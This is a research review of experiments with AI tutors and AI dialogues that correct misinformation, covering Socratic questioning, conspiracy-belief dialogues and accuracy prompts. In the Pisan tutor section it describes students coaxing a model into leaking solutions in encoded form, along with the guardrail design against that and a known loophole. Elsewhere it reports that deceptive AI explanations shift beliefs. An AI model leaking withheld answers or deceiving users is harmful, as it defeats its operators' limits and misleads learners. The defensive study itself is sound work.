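The researchers wrote the advice in eight styles and used each style for five of the claims. In the direct style, they stated the fact that settled the claim, while in the Socratic style they asked about missing information. One claim was that Phil Knight created the sportswear company ASICS, when he actually co-founded Nike. For that claim, they wrote Socratic advice asking how Nike and ASICS were connected.

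Across all eight styles, advice raised accuracy from 56 to 72 percent. Direct statements and step-by-step explanations helped most. Socratic questions produced no detectable improvement, although people spent 18 seconds longer on claims with Socratic questions than on claims with direct advice. People became more confident after every style of advice, including Socratic questions.

People revised their answers after 62.8 percent of the Socratic questions, the lowest rate for any style, and after 79.8 percent of the direct statements. Sabouri and colleagues also give a figure of 6.7 percent for the Socratic revisions and 55.8 percent for the direct ones. Their chart caption defines these figures as the share of revisions towards the right answer minus the share away from it. On that definition, about 53 percent of revisions after a Socratic question were towards the right answer and 47 percent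 were away from it, compared with about 78 and 22 percent after a direct statement. Their text instead describes the figures as how often people who revised ended up with the right answer, which would mean that nearly everyone who revised after a Socratic question ended up with the wrong one. Some revisions were probably only changes in confidence, because the researchers recorded which way people shifted and not whether their final answer was correct.

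Sabouri and colleagues think people kept their opinions when they couldn't answer the assistant's questions. Someone who knows that Nike and ASICS are rivals can use the hint to work out that the claim about Knight is false. Without that knowledge, the hint doesn't help, and people in this experiment couldn't reply to the assistant or get a follow-up question.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment is only weak evidence for it. All participants saw Socratic advice on the same five claims, so the result may reflect unusually hard claims or badly written questions. The results are also hard to interpret because 26 of the 40 claims were false. One style, which mixed obvious nonsense into accurate information, raised accuracy by 18 points. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge that some styles may have done well by making people more sceptical, which helps when most claims are false.

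The questions in the two experiments also gave different kinds of help. Danry and colleagues put the AI's reason into the question, so people had everything they needed to judge the argument. Sabouri and colleagues asked about what was missing, so people had to supply a fact from memory. This could explain why questions helped in one experiment and failed in the other. The topics could explain it too, since people might resist being corrected about migrants but have no reason to resist a fact about shoe companies.

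### Questions about the user's own argument

People have more to draw on when a question is about their own reasoning. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (*Thinking Is Not Writing*, 2026) built MAIKE, a chatbot that questions students about essays they have written. It looks for weak points in an essay, drafts eight questions about them, and picks one that the student should be able to answer without outside research. If an essay claims that getting the right answer means we have learned, MAIKE might ask how a right answer shows learning. If the student replies that she might only have copied the answer, she would then have to decide how to change her essay. MAIKE has instructions not to supply arguments or wording.

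The researchers tested MAIKE with 65 students in four classes at Swiss secondary schools. Students wrote an essay for about 30 minutes, then revised it for about an hour with either MAIKE or a control tutor, assigned at random. The control tutor used the same language model and also had instructions not to give answers or write text. The results below leave out three students who barely attempted the task.

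| | MAIKE | Control tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that discussed ideas | 56% | 44% |
| Students whose overall essay score rose | 40% | 41% |
| Students whose overall essay score fell | 0% | 9% |
| Students whose score for logic rose | 17% | 34% |

Students who used MAIKE talked more about ideas, but their essays were no more likely to improve. The difference in what they talked about was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The essay scores were crude. Each scale had only three levels, and the researchers dropped two of the five scales because the two teachers who marked the essays agreed so poorly on them.

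Favero and colleagues say the trial doesn't directly test Socratic questioning, because both tutors withheld answers and they differed in several other ways. MAIKE analysed each essay, kept track of the student's reasoning and reviewed every revision, while the control tutor worked from a single prompt. MAIKE also typically took 18 seconds to reply, compared with 4 for the control tutor. MAIKE had no clear advantage over the simpler tutor in a single session, but the trial can't show whether the questions helped. Students also didn't write a later essay without AI.

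What students did after a question may have mattered. Students who more often followed a discussion of ideas with a substantial edit tended to improve more if they used MAIKE (correlation 0.49), but not if they used the control tutor (−0.14). However, this was one of 13 such measures. Students also chose for themselves how to work, so those who followed up on ideas may simply have been better writers.

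Favero and colleagues cite two studies with better results. Wang found that second-language writers who used an assistant that only asked questions improved more in their use of evidence and counterarguments than students who got feedback from teachers and classmates. Namaziandost and Teng reported larger gains in critical thinking with a Socratic assistant than with a general chatbot or no AI.

### Teaching people to spot fallacies

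When an assistant questions people's reasoning, they may defend it instead of reconsidering it. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, a tutor designed for learners who do this. A logical fallacy is flawed reasoning that can still persuade people, such as arguing that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of his was involved in scandals.

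LFTutor looks for three parts in the learner's reply: a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumption that connects the two. In this example, the assumption is that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. LFTutor then chooses one of four responses, in this order of priority:

1. if the learner asks what is wrong with the argument, it explains the flaw;
2. if the learner gives too little evidence, it asks for some, such as a case where the friend's conduct harmed the candidate's work;
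3. if the connecting assumption is missing or unsupported, it questions that assumption;
4. if the argument is complete but still faulty, it refutes it.

Only the second and third responses are Socratic, so LFTutor is really a mixture of questioning and telling.

Shi and colleagues tested LFTutor mainly on simulated students, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and used another language model to judge the conversations. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o as tutor asked for evidence in only 11 percent of conversations. A prompt that warned it about common tutoring faults raised this to 96 percent, the same as LFTutor. The warnings helped less with holding a position, which GPT-4o did in 9 percent of conversations with the basic prompt and 48 percent with the warnings, compared with 88 percent for LFTutor. So a prompt may be enough to make a model ask questions, but not to keep it from giving in when a learner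 argues back.

Shi and colleagues also had 20 people argue with LFTutor and with a basic tutor about passages from American presidential debates. Participants rated LFTutor as more helpful for understanding fallacies (4.15 out of 5, against 3.35), but the researchers did not test whether participants could spot a new fallacy on their own afterwards. Such a test would also need to include sound arguments, because LFTutor's lessons covered only faulty ones.

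### How to make a tutor hold back

Language models tend to give away answers under pressure, much as they abandon positions. The guarded tutor in the Turkish trial relied on its prompt to prevent this. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, argues that a prompt alone is not reliable enough when a frustrated student keeps demanding the solution. Pisan built a programming tutor for two university courses that divides help into eight levels and uses separate software to limit how much the language model can give.

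| Level | The most the tutor may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Acknowledge the student's message and encourage them |
| 1 | Restate or clarify the problem |
| 2 | Point to the relevant idea or course material |
| 3 | Ask a leading question about the next step |
| 4 | Describe the approach in words, without code |
| 5 | Work through a different problem |
| 6 | Outline the code, with the key lines left blank |
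| 7 | Show the full solution |

When a student sends a message, the system works roughly like this:

1. An ordinary program sets the highest level of help allowed, using the student's record of what they have mastered. It does not read the message, so the student can't talk it into raising the limit.
2. The language model drafts a reply, with the limit included in its instructions.
3. Another program with fixed rules removes solution code. It also looks for code in disguise, because students had persuaded an earlier model to send the answer in an encoded form.
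4. If the exchange is risky, for instance because the student is trying to extract the answer, a second language model checks the draft against the limit. It does not see the student's message either, so pleading or trickery in the message can't influence it directly. If it objects, the first model gets one chance to revise.

The student's message can still affect the limit in one way. A small language model labels each message, and if the student seems to be asking about their own code, the system raises the limit to at least level 4. A student could therefore paste in any code to get a description of the approach, but this would not be enough to get the solution.

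Pisan tuned the system with scripted students, some of whom sincerely wanted help while others demanded answers or tried to trick the tutor. A stronger language model then reviewed the conversations. In the first run, it rated the tutor as staying within its limit 54 percent of the time. This score was too low because the reviewing model did not have the course materials that the tutor had cited. The true figure was about 77 percent.

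The tutor's failures became subtler as Pisan fixed the obvious ones. At first it gave away fragments of code. Later it avoided code but still left students nothing to find, because it named the mistake in words. For example, it told a student that they had written "less than or equal" where they needed "less than". Pisan changed the instructions so that at low levels the tutor would point to the right area of the code and ask one leading question.

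The system also had to avoid withholding too much. In the first run, the checker flagged 43 percent of replies to sincere students for revision, partly because the system gave capable students a low limit to make them work harder, which left too little room to help them with a real bug. Pisan treats excessive refusal as a failure because frustrated students will go to an ordinary chatbot that can give them the whole answer.

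By the final run, the tutor stayed within its limit every time and the checker no longer objected to any replies to sincere students. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because each run had only about two dozen messages and Pisan had adjusted the system to fix failures on the same kinds of script. Even if the messages had been a random sample of real ones, 24 without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12 percent. The test also involved no real students, so it can't show whether anyone learned more because the tutor held back.

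### When a question can work

A question can help people reason only if they know enough to answer it or the assistant gives them what they are missing. The woman with the beetroot message probably doesn't know what the study compared the juice with. An assistant could tell her that the volunteers drank either juice or water, then ask what this shows about tablets, so that she still has to draw the conclusion herself.

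The assistant would also have to judge how much help to give. Pisan's system records each student's progress, so it can allow more help for those who have mastered less. An assistant working with someone for the first time would have to find out what they know. It could ask one question, then explain if the reply showed that they were lost. Rephrasing the question would help only if the wording was the problem. MAIKE has a button that rephrases questions, which suits an essay about a student's own opinions but would not help someone who has never heard of ASICS.

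The evidence for this rule comes mostly from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. A direct test would give half the participants the relevant facts beforehand, then randomly assign everyone to get either a question or an explanation. If knowledge is what matters, questions should work much better for people who have the facts than for people who don't. The test should use both divisive and neutral topics, in case questions help mainly because people resist being told they are wrong.

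The assistant's questions also need to lead to correct conclusions. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 589 people, found that deceptive AI explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than an incorrect verdict alone did. A leading question can carry the same bad reasoning, and people might trust the conclusion more because they think they reached it themselves. None of the experiments with questions tested this. A more open question, such as what evidence would settle the matter, would be less likely to mislead people but would require them to know more.

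A question that helps a student at the time may not build a lasting skill. Pisan plans a trial in which students take a test without the tutor two weeks after finishing a unit. It would compare students who had no tutor, students whose tutor withheld solutions, and students whose tutor could explain solutions in full. Because both tutored groups would use the same system, the trial could isolate the effect of withholding solutions, which the Turkish trial could not.

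## AI dialogues that correct false beliefs, and the skill they leave behind

An assistant can argue with people about their existing beliefs instead of asking questions. In the best-known experiments of this kind, a short conversation with an AI lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect was still there two months later. Those experiments mainly measured what people thought of the theory they had discussed. In a smaller, month-long study, people showed no sign of getting better at judging new items on their own.

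### Conversations with conspiracy believers

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs by the needs they meet, such as belonging to a group, and concluded that evidence does little to change them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether earlier corrections had instead failed because they were too weak and too general. One person may doubt the moon landings because the flag seems to wave, and another because of something a relative said. A language model can respond to each person's reasons, which a standard leaflet may not address.

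The procedure had four steps:

1. People described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it.
2. An AI model condensed this into a single statement, and people rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100.
3. They discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. The model argued against it, responding to the reasons each person had given.
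4. They rated the statement again.

The researchers randomly assigned other believers to a control group that talked to the AI about an unrelated subject. This group matters because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them.

The dialogues reduced belief by about 20 percent, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on the scale. Belief fell across many theories and among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Costello and colleagues recontacted participants from the first of their two experiments after 10 days and after two months, and the effect remained.

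Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell, although each dialogue covered only one. This is the closest these experiments come to showing transfer, but people may have become more doubtful of all conspiracy theories, including true ones, without getting better at telling which are true.

In 2026, the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that the paper and the analysis code had applied the rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a corrected data set, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. With the corrected data, the main analyses include 2,044 people, compared with 2,190 in the original abstract, and the fall in belief is still about 20 percent.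 In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

### Taking the dialogue apart

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time to test whether the dialogues worked because of the facts or because people found the AI neutral, friendly or tireless. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and their second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

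| Version of the conversation | Experiment | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 1 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 1 | 13.8 |
| Presented to people as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| People warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 1 | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
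| Standard dialogue | 2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 2 | 11.8 |
| Dialogue about an unrelated subject | 2 | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the standard dialogue. In that version, the AI still told people their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

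The experiment is good evidence that the AI's case against the theory accounts for most of the effect. It can't show which part of that case matters, because the instruction removed facts, sources and logical argument together. It could also reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the full effect, so it could have missed a modest contribution from tone or length.

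Most believers became less sure of their theory but did not abandon it. In the second experiment, 23 percent of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after the standard dialogue, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. On average, belief fell 0.88 standard deviations more in the dialogue group than in the control group. That difference looks large partly because only people in the top half of the scale could take part, which narrowed the spread of ratings.

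A single message produced an estimated 79 percent of the effect (interval 58 to 101 percent). So people could get most of the correction by reading one reply, without answering questions or defending their view.

The AI's questions do not seem to have contributed much either. A language model rated the AI's opening messages in the first experiment for 16 persuasive strategies, and the researchers grouped strategies that tended to occur together. Rebutting people's claims and citing sources were associated with larger falls in belief. Socratic questioning was loosely grouped with building rapport, and that group had no detectable relation to the size of the fall. This is weak evidence about questions in particular, because questioning fit the group poorly and the researchers did not experimentally vary how many questions the AI asked.

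Other teams have looked at whether the effect depends on people trusting a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. The preprint, *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, describes a preregistered experiment with 955 people, some of whom discussed unfounded beliefs that did not involve a conspiracy. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, go further, concluding that chatbots succeed even though people see them as AI. The ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, reports that short dialogues also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

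The effect still depends somewhat on trust. In data that Costello and colleagues pooled from three experiments, it was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI, though it was still nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who had reason to think a model was politically biased rated it up to 0.31 SD less persuasive. An AI could also use this ability to build a case for something false.

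### Three sessions over four weeks

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, adapted the conspiracy-dialogue method to study skill. They asked people to tell real news pictures and captions from AI-fabricated ones. Their chatbot ran on GPT-4o and could search the web for the caption. They prompted it to act as an expert in detecting fake images and to persuade people of the right answer. The researchers had tested the system on 55 items and dropped the six it got wrong, so it should have been reliable on the remaining 49.

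Participants took part in week 0, week 2 and week 4. Each session had three stages:

1. **Before the AI:** they judged four items alone, two real and two fake, and said how confident they were.
2. **With the AI:** they discussed the same four items with the chatbot, for up to nine exchanges each, and judged them again.
3. **After the AI:** they judged four new items alone.

The study recruited 105 people. Of these, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67.

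| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the AI, compared with before it on the same items | +21.3 points |
| After the AI on new items, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Before the AI, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points (could be chance) |

The gain with the AI was 22, 15 and 26 points in the three sessions. People who started with the wrong answer changed it after 81 percent of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it after 99 percent.

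The later fall in accuracy on new items came almost entirely from the fakes, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points from one session to the next. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had simply become more trusting, they should have accepted more of the real items as well, unless they were already accepting nearly all of them. So by week 4, people had probably become worse at telling real from fake at the end of a session, though it is harder to explain why.

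### No gain, or a loss?

Rani and colleagues suggest that the AI may have weakened people's ability to detect misinformation. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that using the chatbot didn't build a lasting skill.

The main difficulty is that the study had no comparison group. Everyone used the AI, so the study can't show how people's accuracy would have changed if they had judged the same items alone for a month. The last stage of each session came after as many as 36 exchanges with the chatbot, and people earned $8 a session however well they did. By the third session, some may have been tired or bored and rushed through the final items. Rani and colleagues mention mental fatigue as a possible cause.

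Accuracy at the start of a session is a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. It fell by 6.8 points, with an interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The data therefore don't establish a loss, but they are hard to reconcile with a substantial gain. This interpretation assumes that the items were equally difficult each week and that people's effort stayed the same.

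The fall at the end of sessions was 8.5 points larger than the fall at the start, but that difference could easily be chance rather than an effect of the AI. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives an interval for the difference of about −4 to +20 points.

Each stage also had only four items, so one extra mistake lowered a person's score by 25 points. A few harder fakes in week 4 could have lowered the average without any change in skill. Dropout is less likely to explain the decline, because the researchers compared the same 67 people in every week. But people who finished three sessions may differ from those who left, so the result may not apply to everyone who started.

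The number of ratings is unclear too. The paper gives 4,536, but 67 people judging four items at each of three stages in each of three sessions would produce only 2,412. The main statistical test on the final stage fits the smaller figure.

The researchers searched the conversations for signs of growing dependence, using lists of keywords. People's agreement with the chatbot rose from about 21 to 28.5 percent, while its questions to them became less common. However, the list of agreeing words includes "okay" and "sure", which people may also type when they want to move on. Over the month, 18 of the 67 people became more confident in their written comments that the AI was teaching them something. One complained in week 0 that the chatbot cited no sources, but said in week 4 that it had taught them to check several. Checking several sources is sound advice, but it helps only people who stop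 to look something up.

Trattner cites a similar case from medicine, an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop is worrying, but other things may also have changed at the clinics over that time.

### Guiding questions and later accuracy

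The chatbot sometimes asked questions, such as which details of an item the user could verify. Rani and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in each conversation, then correlated each strategy with accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy while the AI was available (−0.18), though this could be chance. They also correlated with higher accuracy on new items afterwards (+0.29), a result that was only just significant.

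Research on desirable difficulties would predict this pattern, but that doesn't show that the questions caused it. Nobody assigned people to receive more or fewer questions. The chatbot's messages depended partly on what the user wrote, and a thoughtful user gives a chatbot more to ask about.

The correlation between guiding questions and people's accuracy before talking to the AI was even stronger, at +0.46. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned from questions in earlier sessions. A simpler explanation is that people who were already good at spotting fakes had conversations with more guiding questions. They would also do better afterwards, whether or not the questions taught them anything.

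The sample is also small. Guiding questions appeared in 40 cases, or 83 percent, which implies a total of 48 and leaves only eight without them for comparison. The paper doesn't define what a case is. With up to 21 strategies and three measures of accuracy, a few correlations would look significant by chance.

The same caution applies to strategies that looked harmful. Asking people how confident they were was associated with lower accuracy afterwards (−0.42), but the chatbot may have asked this mostly when people seemed unsure. Experiments that randomly assign people to receive questions or explanations avoid this problem, but their results, as described above, are mixed.

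### How a belief can change without a skill

These results are consistent with each other. People need to remember a fact, or just the conclusion, to stay corrected about one claim, but to judge a new claim they need to know what to look for and where to find it.

One of Rani and colleagues' conversations shows the difference. A participant thought a picture of people voting in a Kyrgyz village was probably fake, because the soldiers in it made the scene look staged. The chatbot replied that news outlets had reported the vote, and that soldiers often guard polling stations in countries with political instability. The participant ended up completely sure the picture was real, which it was. They had learned something about elections in Kyrgyzstan, but little that would help them judge a picture of a flood.

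In another conversation, the item was a fake about the World Economic Forum. The participant already suspected this and asked who ran the organisation and why he had founded it. The chatbot answered without mentioning the picture. The participant became more confident in the right answer but didn't learn any way to recognise a fabricated image.

The conspiracy dialogues worked in much the same way. The AI supplied the relevant facts, but people would not have the facts they needed the next time they met a doubtful claim. Someone who learns that the flag on the moon had a rod along its top edge may never again find the waving flag suspicious, but knowing this won't help them judge a rumour about a vaccine.

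Some arguments are easier to reuse than others. For example, the AI pointed out that faking the moon landings would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for more than 50 years, and the same reasoning applies to many other supposed plots. Costello and colleagues classed only 4 percent of GPT-4's claims as logical inferences of this kind, compared with 16 percent of GPT-5.2's. Newer models may therefore give people more arguments they could reuse. Reusing such arguments may also help explain why belief in unrelated conspiracies fell in the 2024 study, although most of GPT-4's claims were of other kinds. To find out whether people pick up these arguments, researchers would need to show them new theories, some true and some false, and ask why they believe or reject each one.

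Rani and colleagues' study can't show whether corrected beliefs and unaided skill diverged in the same people. In weeks 2 and 4, participants also judged two items from the previous session, but the researchers left those answers out of their analysis.

### A protocol for measuring what remains

Trattner's protocol, first posted in August 2026, sets out an experiment that could separate these outcomes. It randomly assigns people to one of four kinds of practice:

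- **answer-first AI**, which gives a verdict and explanation before people record their own judgment;
- **evidence-first AI**, which shows people evidence and asks for their judgment before giving the same verdict and explanation;
- **active practice**, in which people check similar claims without AI;
- **no additional practice**, in which people spend the same time on something unrelated.

The first two groups correspond roughly to the assistant that judges the beetroot message immediately and the one that shows the study and waits. The other two provide the comparisons that Rani and colleagues lacked.

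Everyone first judges some claims alone to give the researchers a baseline. After the practice, people in the AI groups judge new claims, with the assistant available for a random subset. This measures how much worse they do without it. One to two weeks later, all four groups judge more new claims without AI, ranging from claims similar to the practice ones to very different ones. Finally, the researchers tell everyone the correct answers.

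The test straight after practice is itself a form of practice, so it could change the result of the later test. Trattner advises having a random part of each group skip the first test. He also advises rotating the claims, so that the claims some people practice on are used to test others. An unusually hard set of claims in the final week would then be less likely to look like a loss of skill.

Trattner uses the phrase *verification on loan* for a possible result in which people do much better while the assistant is available, but only about as well as a comparison group on the later test. The label depends on that group, because people who only match those who practised without AI may still have learned a good deal.

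To show that two groups did about equally well, researchers must decide beforehand how small a difference is too small to matter, say 5 percentage points, and then show that the whole margin of error around the measured difference lies within that range. Failing to find a statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small study might have missed a real one. Rani and colleagues' results look as though people could verify claims with the AI's help but didn't keep the skill, but the results can't establish this without a comparison group.

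The protocol needs many participants because it has four groups and a delayed test, and a test after two weeks can't measure the effects of using an assistant for years. If the AI is always right, the experiment also can't show how people learn from one that makes mistakes. That gap is important because imperfect AI fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones even while they had the help, a finding Trattner attributes to DeVerna and colleagues.

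Trattner and his collaborators tested part of this design. They randomly assigned 552 American adults to answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or practice with sources, using ten health claims. About eight days later, 474 of the adults returned and judged 16 new claims, with cards that showed evidence but no AI verdict.

Immediately after practice, people were more accurate with the AI than without it, by 19 points in the answer-first group and 28 in the evidence-first group. But everyone had the AI for the first four claims and not for the last four, so fatigue could explain part of the gap.

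A week later, the people who had been required to judge the evidence first did no better than those who had simply received the answer and, if anything, did slightly worse. Their odds of being right were 21 percent lower, with an interval from 38 percent lower to no difference. If the answer-first group had got 70 percent of the claims right, the evidence-first group would have got about 65 percent. Trattner also tested whether the two groups were within 5 points of each other, but the result was inconclusive.

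## Accuracy prompts and other nudges to stop and think

Trattner's evidence-first assistant required people to judge a claim before they saw a verdict. An *accuracy prompt* requires much less of them, since it is only a short reminder to consider whether something is true. They have to answer with what they already know. If the woman with the beetroot message were about to forward it, a prompt might make her wonder whether it was accurate, but she wouldn't learn from it that the study never tested tablets.

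Accuracy prompts make people slightly less willing to share false news soon after they see the prompt. There is little evidence that the effect outlasts the session, and researchers have hardly tested whether people learn anything from the prompts.

### Why people share stories they wouldn't believe

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, compared three explanations for why people share false news:

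- *confusion*: they think the story is true;
- *preference*: they care less about accuracy than about something else, such as helping their party;
- *inattention*: they care about accuracy, but social media draws their attention to other things, such as what their friends will like.

In their first experiment, about a thousand Americans who sometimes shared political content saw 36 headlines, half of them false. Some people said whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would consider sharing it.

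| Difference between headlines | Judged accurate | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|---|
| True compared with false | +56 points | +6 points |
| Favouring their own party compared with the other | +10 points | +19 points |

Participants could tell true headlines from false ones fairly well but barely used this ability when deciding what to share. Only 16 percent of Republicans believed a false headline about the arrest of more than 500 migrants with suicide vests, but 51 percent would have considered sharing it. Mistaking false headlines for true ones can't explain that gap. Caring more about other things than accuracy could, but when asked how important it was to share only accurate news, participants most often answered "extremely important".

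A reminder about accuracy can help separate the two remaining explanations, because it should help people who care about accuracy but have lost sight of it, and make no difference to people who don't care. Pennycook and colleagues asked a random half of participants to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline, supposedly to help prepare another study. Everyone then said how likely they would be to share 24 other headlines. In two experiments with about 1,500 people in total, the prompt lowered willingness to share false headlines by 5 to 6 points on a 100-point scale and didn't affect willingness to share true ones. In another experiment, asking people how funny a headline was had no such effect, so the benefit doesn't come from interruption alone.

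The last survey experiment estimated how much each explanation contributes. One group had to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. For every 100 false headlines the control group would have shared, this group would have shared about 49. They had rated 33 of those as accurate and 16 as inaccurate. Pennycook and colleagues therefore attribute 51 percent of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33 percent to confusion and 16 percent to preference. The margins of error are wide, and the difference between inattention and confusion could be due to chance.

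The estimate for inattention may also be too high. People who have just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, even if they would at home. The method would count their embarrassment as restored attention. The figure for preference leaves out some of the influence of party loyalty, because loyalty can also make people believe a false story, and the method counts that belief as confusion.

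### A message to 5,379 Twitter users

What people say they would share may differ from what they do share, so Pennycook and colleagues also ran a test on Twitter. They chose 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. They sent each user a private message asking how accurate they thought one non-political headline was. They randomised the date of each message, then compared what users shared in the 24 hours after receiving it with what was shared by users who had not yet received one.

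Fact-checkers had scored news sites for quality, giving Infowars 0.02, Fox News 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93. The sites these users shared averaged 0.34 before the message, which raised the average by 0.007, or about 2 percent. The increase was nearly 5 percent excluding days when users would not have tweeted anyway. The paper also reports that discernment, the number of links shared to mainstream sites minus the number shared to false or highly partisan ones, became 2.8 times as high.

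The effect was tiny, but it probably didn't come from picking a favorable analysis, since 82 percent of the 192 versions of the analysis the researchers tried gave a significant result. They couldn't tell who had read the message, so the effect on people who did may have been larger. The message improved plain retweets but not posts where users added their own words. This fits the inattention account, because plain retweeting takes less thought.

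### What a 72 percent rise amounts to

In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (2022), Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 accuracy-prompt experiments their group completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven of these were unpublished, and including them guards against reporting only the successes. The prompts included questions about a headline, a short video, tips for checking news, and a message that most people think accuracy is important.

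Pennycook and Rand measured *sharing discernment*, which is willingness to share true headlines minus willingness to share false ones. Prompts raised it by 72 percent on average. One way to picture this increase is to treat the average ratings in these experiments as the chance that people would share each of 1,000 true and 1,000 false headlines.

| | True headlines shared | False headlines shared | Difference | False share of the total |
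|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 396 | 341 | 55 | 46% |
| Accuracy prompt | 404 | 309 | 95 | 43% |

The difference between the numbers of true and false headlines shared grows by 40, from 55 to 95. That is a rise of 73 percent, close to the 72 percent from the researchers' statistical model. People share 32 fewer false headlines and 8 more true ones, though the increase in true ones could be due to chance. But the drop in false headlines shared is only about 9 percent, and the false portion of what people share falls by only 3 percentage points. The percentage rise in discernment is so large because discernment was very low to begin with.

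At the same rates, if only one headline in ten were false, the false portion of what people share would fall from 8.7 to 7.8 percent. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024) tests a blunter prompt, which told people to consider accuracy and that most Americans think it matters. As the title indicates, nudges can still work when false posts are rare, although the paper describes the usual effects of accuracy prompts as small to very small.

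### An independent replication and a test in 16 countries

Outside researchers have found a smaller effect. Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) reported in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* that rating one headline for accuracy nearly tripled discernment in what people would share about the pandemic. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated that experiment with 701 people and found no effect, then recruited another 882, as planned. In the combined sample, the prompt raised discernment by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.8 in Pennycook and Rand's pooled analysis.

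Even that result is fairly weak evidence. The researchers did not correct for testing the data twice, and a separate Bayesian analysis found the data only 1.7 times more likely if the prompt worked than if it didn't.

The results of the two experiments are more alike than "nearly tripled" suggests. In both, people who had seen the prompt preferred true headlines to false ones by 0.14 SD. The control group's preference was 0.05 SD in the original and 0.10 SD in the replication, so the prompted group's preference was 2.8 times as large in the original and 1.4 times as large in the replication. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that people may have become more alert to false claims about the virus by the time of their study, which would leave less room for a prompt to improve their discernment.

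Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, tested accuracy prompts with 34,286 social media users, using headlines about COVID-19. Both the prompts and brief tips on spotting false news generally improved the quality of what people were willing to share. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, report that the prompts in that experiment reduced false sharing by 9.4 percent, close to the figure from the American studies. The 16-country team included Pennycook and Rand, so the experiment extends their finding to other places but isn't an independent check.

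### Does thinking serve the truth or the party?

A rival view holds that people reason partly to protect their standing in a group, which the legal scholar Dan Kahan calls *identity-protective cognition*. If so, asking partisans to think could make things worse, because someone who thinks harder about a story that favors her party will find better excuses for believing it.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested this with 1,635 Americans. One group first judged each headline under time pressure while holding something else in memory, which left them little capacity to reason. They then judged it again with no time limit or memory task. A comparison group judged each headline only once, without time pressure. If people use reasoning to defend their party, time to think should have widened the gap between their judgments of headlines that favored their own side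 and those that favored the other.

Having more time to think corrected some mistakes without making people more partisan. They believed fewer false headlines, their belief in true headlines hardly changed, and the partisan gap stayed about the same.

Other results are consistent with this. In all 16 countries, people who preferred analytic thinking, or did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Pennycook and Rand found that prompts improved sharing decisions more for headlines that favoured a person's own party, probably because people were already more willing to share those.

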